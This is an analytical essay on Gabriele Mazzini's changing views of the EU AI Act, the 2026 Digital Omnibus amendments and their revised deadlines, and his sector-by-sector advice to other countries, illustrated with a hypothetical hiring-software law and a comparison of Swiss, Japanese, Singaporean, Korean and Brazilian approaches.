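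In an interview with the Neue Zürcher Zeitung on 12 September, translated into English by Silicon Continent, Mazzini said he wants the EU to "stop [the AI Act] and undo what already applies—or change it substantially". He also doubts "whether AI technology should be regulated at all" and thinks the EU should have closed specific legal gaps instead.

Mazzini's remark about regulating AI "at all" may be less of a reversal than it sounds. He never wanted rules for the technology as such, and closing specific gaps is still regulation. He may have meant that the Act had become the technology law he had tried to avoid. The translation has an ellipsis just before the remark, which makes his meaning harder to determine.

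The call to undo existing rules is a real change. The rules that applied in September 2025 were the first eight bans, a duty to train staff in the use of AI, and the rules for general-purpose models. Undoing all of them would have lifted the ban on social scoring, which was in the proposal he drafted. None of his criticisms of the bans is a reason to lift it. His alternative, to change the law substantially, fits his criticisms much better.

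His views may also have changed less than his tone. According to SHIFT's programme notes, he was worried enough in 2024 to resign. An official can't easily call for the repeal of a law that his employer is about to enforce. By September 2025, calling for a halt was also no longer unusual. According to Erixon, the Danish government had already asked for a pause, and Draghi asked for one four days after Mazzini's interview.

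### What the EU did instead

The Commission refused to halt the law. On 22 September 2025, ten days after the interview, its director for data, Yvo Volman, told a parliamentary committee that an "overall moratorium" was "not on the table". Kroet's *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* presents his statement as a response to Draghi and to businesses that wanted a two-year delay, and doesn't mention Mazzini.

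Two months later the Commission proposed a partial pause. Under its Digital Omnibus on AI of 19 November, the high-risk rules would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or similar tools were ready. The deadlines for starting were December 2027 or August 2028. Parliament and the Council dropped the condition that standards be ready and fixed the start dates at those deadlines. Companies can now plan for a date, but the rules could again take effect before the standards are ready.

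The legislature also kept some duties that the Commission had wanted to drop. Companies must still support their staff's knowledge of AI, though they no longer have to ensure a particular level of it. They must also still register systems that they have judged harmless but whose use is on the high-risk list. Niestadt reports that the Commission expected to save companies up to €429.5 million a year, more than half of it from the change to staff training. That estimate no longer fits the law, because the legislature kept part of the training duty.

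The amendments, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). That was six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. The dates are now as follows:

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
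| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |
| National sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk uses listed in the annex, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

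This is far from what Mazzini asked for. The high-risk rules were delayed by 12 or 16 months, but the rules for general-purpose models, which he blames for much of the trouble, were not. The compute threshold is unchanged, to the annoyance of the technology lobby CCIA, which called it "outdated" in a statement quoted in Armangau's *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*. Both bans he criticises are also unchanged.

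Machinery is the main exception. The Omnibus takes AI in machines out of the Act's high-risk regime and requires the Commission to write matching requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. For other products, such as medical devices and toys, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing law protects people equally well, so that the corresponding AI Act duties can be reduced. Both changes respond to the overlaps that companies complain about and move towards the sector-by-sector approach Mazzini prefers. No public comment from him on the Omnibus has been found.

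Even this limited delay has critics on both sides. Erixon had warned that a pause of one or two years would only postpone a bad law, and Raposo thinks that is what happened. Mazzini can agree with them, since he wanted a rewrite as well as a stop. The objection from consumer groups is harder for him to answer. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch told Armangau that, under the Commission's proposal, someone could be refused a loan because of a biased model without knowing it. Mazzini wanted credit scoring checked in advance, and a full halt would have delayed those checks longer than the Omnibus does.

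## What he advises other countries that are writing AI laws

Mazzini gave his advice to other countries in interviews and slides from 2024 and 2025, and he has never published a plan for them. Most of the advice can be arranged as a series of steps that a legislator could follow.

His public advice is general, though he may have told ministers something more specific in private. EY describes him as an adviser on AI regulation "across the world", and he told Aurora Live that he had travelled from South America to Asia since leaving the Commission. Neither interview names a government he has advised. The OECD lists him as a speaker at the 2024 Serbia summit of the Global Partnership on AI, an international group of governments, but doesn't give his topic.

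### The steps

1. Watch how the EU law works before copying it. Mazzini told EY that Switzerland can observe the Act's benefits and drawbacks with "no time constraint", and that the same goes for any country still deciding.
2. Find out what existing law already covers, and act on evidence. Both were among his original aims for the AI Act, according to Mazzini's slides of August 2025. The slides list at least nine other EU initiatives that overlapped with the Act, on subjects such as product liability, online platforms and consumer credit.
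3. Build technical expertise inside government. "You need to know what you want to regulate", he told Aurora Live. Officials need to talk to companies, but without their own experts they can't judge what the companies tell them. He admitted that the need for this was not obvious at the Commission at first.
4. Plan the staff and money for enforcement "from the get-go, not after the law has been agreed". This also comes from the Aurora Live interview, where he pointed out that countries differ in their capacity to run a law like the AI Act.
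5. Start sector by sector, with "very limited and clear high-risk use cases". This step and the two after it come from the second part of Spence's article.
6. Build the supervising bodies gradually, and adjust the rules as they learn.
7. Give small firms "real, courageous exemptions", which the EU did not do.

Several of these steps repeat his "original objectives & ideas" from the slides. He wanted to be "grounded & humble", build on existing law, focus on the overall framework and its governance, cover a limited but adjustable set of uses, and think early about implementation. He adds that "one AI law cannot solve all AI related problems" and sums this up as "less is more".

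He wrote that list in 2025, after the law had disappointed him, and his 2021 proposal matches it only in part. The proposal reused the mechanisms of product law and kept its list of uses adjustable. But in the same slides he includes "limited/nascent expertise" and the small number of AI uses in Europe among the difficulties. A legislator who insisted on proper evidence might not have proposed a general AI law in 2021, but a government that wants AI checked before it does damage, as he did, has to act on little evidence.

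### What there is to watch

His first step is easy to accept but hard to carry out. The EU's rules for high-risk uses now start in December 2027, so a country that wants to see two years of results will have to wait until the end of 2029. For now it can learn from the preparations, which have mostly shown that late standards and slow authorities can delay a law. If the EU had halted the Act, as Mazzini asked in September 2025, other countries would have had even less to observe.

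In the summer of 2024 he saw an advantage in going first. He told Samila that other countries would have to look at the EU's law and decide how to relate to it, "as opposed to starting from scratch". He told EY that there was an advantage in going second. Both can be true, since the EU gains influence by going first and other countries can learn from its experience. But the EU will lose that influence if other countries see that its law works badly.

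Some EU rules will affect companies abroad, whatever their own parliaments decide. A Swiss company that sells AI in the EU has to follow the Act there, and Mazzini told Aurora Live that companies may find it simpler to use one compliance system everywhere. People call this the Brussels effect. His slides list the hope for this effect, with a question mark, among the challenges of an AI law. A country also gains less from lighter rules at home, because companies that export AI to the EU still have to meet the EU's.

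Anyone who does copy the Act should check which version they have. Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* (2025) compares the EU's law with those of South Korea and Japan, but its EU definition of AI comes from the Commission's 2021 proposal. That definition relies on an annex of techniques that the legislature deleted.

### An example: software that screens job applicants

Mazzini has not publicly applied these steps to a particular country, so the following example is hypothetical, with invented numbers. He does think there is "sound reasoning" behind treating hiring software as high-risk. In the first part of Spence's article, he cites Amazon's experimental program for rating CVs, which had learned from past applications, mostly from men, and gave women lower ratings.

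Suppose a country has discrimination and data protection laws and a labour inspectorate, but no AI law, and its employers have started buying software that ranks job applicants. The country can't yet learn from the EU how well rules for such software work, so it would do better to look at New York City, which has required yearly bias audits of some hiring software since 2023.

Next the country checks its existing law for gaps. An employer may not reject a woman for being a woman, whether a manager or a program makes the choice. But a rejected applicant usually doesn't know that software ranked her, let alone how it ranked the men, so she has no evidence to take to court.

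The government then hires a few engineers to run pairs of CVs, identical except for the applicant's sex, through the products on the market. If the scores within pairs differ, the government has evidence of a problem. If they rarely differ, it may need only a limited law.

Before parliament votes, it should know how often the budget will allow inspectors to check each product. If there are 300 products and the inspectorate wants to check each one every three years, it must do 100 checks a year. At 20 working days per check, that takes 2,000 days of work, or ten inspectors who each work 200 days a year. If the finance ministry pays for only three inspectors, each product will be checked about once every ten years.

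The law covers only software that ranks or rejects applicants. The maker has to test it for bias and send the results to the inspectorate, and the employer has to tell applicants about the software and explain its part in a rejection. There are no fines in the first year, while the inspectorate learns its job. The law can be extended later to software for promotions and dismissals.

Small makers get simpler paperwork but still have to do the bias test. Mazzini would set the size limit by turnover, but a tiny company may have one enormous customer, so the number of applicants its software ranks would be a better measure of the harm it could do.

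| | AI Act | Illustrative law |
|---|---|---|
| Uses covered | Hiring, promotion, dismissal, allocating tasks and monitoring staff, plus seven other areas | Ranking or rejecting applicants |
| Maker's duties before sale | Risk management, data quality, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy, a conformity assessment, CE mark and registration | A bias test, with the results sent to the inspectorate |
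| What applicants learn | That the employer uses such a system and, on request, its role in the decision | The same |
| Small makers | Same requirements, with simpler forms and lower fees | Simpler paperwork, same bias test |
| Start | December 2027 | Once the inspectors are in place |

The third row is awkward for Mazzini's argument. The Commission's proposal did not make employers tell applicants about the software or explain its role. Parliament wanted both duties, and the final Act includes them. His slides list "increased obligations on deployers" among the changes that made the law too complex, but in this example those obligations close the gap. Cutting the Act back to his original proposal would remove them.

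Mazzini later suggested closing specific legal gaps instead, in a September 2025 interview that Silicon Continent translated. The country could then do without an AI law. For example, it could amend its discrimination law to require employers who rank applicants automatically to say so, and to justify the ranking if one group does much worse than another. The amendment would cover both a neural network and a spreadsheet formula, so nobody would have to define AI.

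But such an amendment applies only after the rejection, and only if somebody complains. This is close to the American approach, which Mazzini contrasted with the European one in 2024 while defending checks before a product goes on sale. He hasn't said whether he would now drop those checks.

### One law or several

In November 2024 Mazzini told Aurora Live that he would like to see the risk-based approach "adopted widely". About four months later he recommended going sector by sector, because a law for all industries "inevitably ends up being too broad". These positions are more compatible than they seem, because a health ministry, for example, can set stricter rules for riskier uses within medicine alone. He had given up on the horizontal approach of one law for all industries, which he had chosen himself.

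His main public argument for a single law covering every sector was that it would prevent barriers between member states. That argument was weak to begin with, because it justifies applying the same rules in every country, but not in every sector. The EU could have passed separate EU-wide laws on hiring software and credit scoring. The argument hardly applies at all to a country with a single national legislature.

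There are better arguments for a horizontal law. If the maker of the CV software in the example also sells it to universities for choosing students, the hiring law doesn't cover that use, whereas the AI Act covers both. With separate laws, the company might also face two definitions of a provider and two sets of forms for nearly the same program. Banks and medicines usually have strong regulators already, but hiring often has no regulator with technical staff, so a government that relies on sector regulators may do the least in areas like hiring, where the most work is needed.

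Expertise is another difficulty. The AI Act requires national authorities to understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights, among other things, and Silicon Continent doubts that Europe has enough people who do. Five sector regulators would compete for the same few experts unless they shared a central team. Mazzini accepts part of this, since he told Spence that a sector-specific approach would have needed "strong regulatory coordination".

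The vagueness that Raposo criticises and the overlap with sector laws that companies complain about weigh against all this. ECIPE's *Empires of Exceptionalism* goes further than Mazzini and argues that in fast-moving fields, laws that don't mention a technology often work better than laws about it, which soon go out of date. ECIPE's claim that only the EU regulates AI through binding law is no longer true, since South Korea and Vietnam now have AI laws in force.

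Others still recommend the EU's approach. An opinion piece in Fortune (2024) advises countries to learn from it and cites the regulatory sandboxes as proof that the Act leaves room for innovation. The sandboxes are weak evidence while most member states have yet to show what theirs can do. The companies and civil society groups that Hacker and colleagues interviewed are more persuasive, since they deal with the Act's overlaps and mostly still want a single law.

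The order Mazzini recommends seems sensible for a country that is just starting to regulate AI, because it can extend a narrow law later, while the EU has found it very hard to shrink a broad one. However, people in the sectors regulated last have to wait for protection. He gives little advice on how to choose which sector to regulate first.

### What five countries have done

None of the sources on these countries credits Mazzini with their choices. South Korea and Brazil held their main votes in December 2024, before he publicly recommended regulating AI sector by sector.

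Switzerland's approach is closest to his advice. In February 2025 its government, the Federal Council, decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and to change Swiss law sector by sector where possible. The Federal Council wants general rules only in central areas that affect fundamental rights, such as data protection, and asked for a draft by the end of 2026.

Japan's general AI law has been in force since 4 June 2025, according to PPC Land's *Asia's AI laws are finally here and they couldn't be more different*. The law is mostly meant to promote AI. It asks companies to cooperate with government policy but sets no fines.

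Singapore has no general AI law. Its government publishes voluntary frameworks and offers companies tools for testing their systems. Mazzini told Spence that Singapore and Japan emphasize experimentation and support more than binding rules. He did not present either country as a model, and said that neither their strategy nor the EU's is perfect.

South Korea's AI law is horizontal, like the EU's, but much lighter. Only six of its 43 articles put duties on businesses, according to the International Bar Association's *South Korea hopes to become AI leader*, and most of the rest deal with government support for AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* notes that the law bans no uses and has lower fines. Its stricter category includes hiring. The law took effect on 22 January 2026, almost two years before the EU's rules for high-risk uses, so countries that want to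 see how a horizontal law works in practice can start with South Korea. However, DigiconAsia's *South Korea to enforce world’s first comprehensive AI law* (2025) reported a grace period because the government expected companies not to be ready.

Brazil has stayed closest to the EU. A Senate draft described by Brasil de Fato sorted AI systems into excessive and high risk and set duties for each level. The Senate passed a version of the bill in December 2024. *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA* (Bioni, Mendes and Almeida, 2025) argues that Brazil should copy neither Europe nor Texas.

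The bill then had the kind of problem that Mazzini's fourth step is meant to prevent. It gives new powers to the data protection authority, but under Brazil's constitution only the executive may propose a law that expands the administration in this way. Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act* says the government had to send a second bill in December 2025 to fix this, and that the main bill is still waiting for a report in the lower house, the Câmara dos Deputados. An official had told the Câmara that 42 public bodies were already running 117 AI systems, and that eight of those bodies had guidelines for them.
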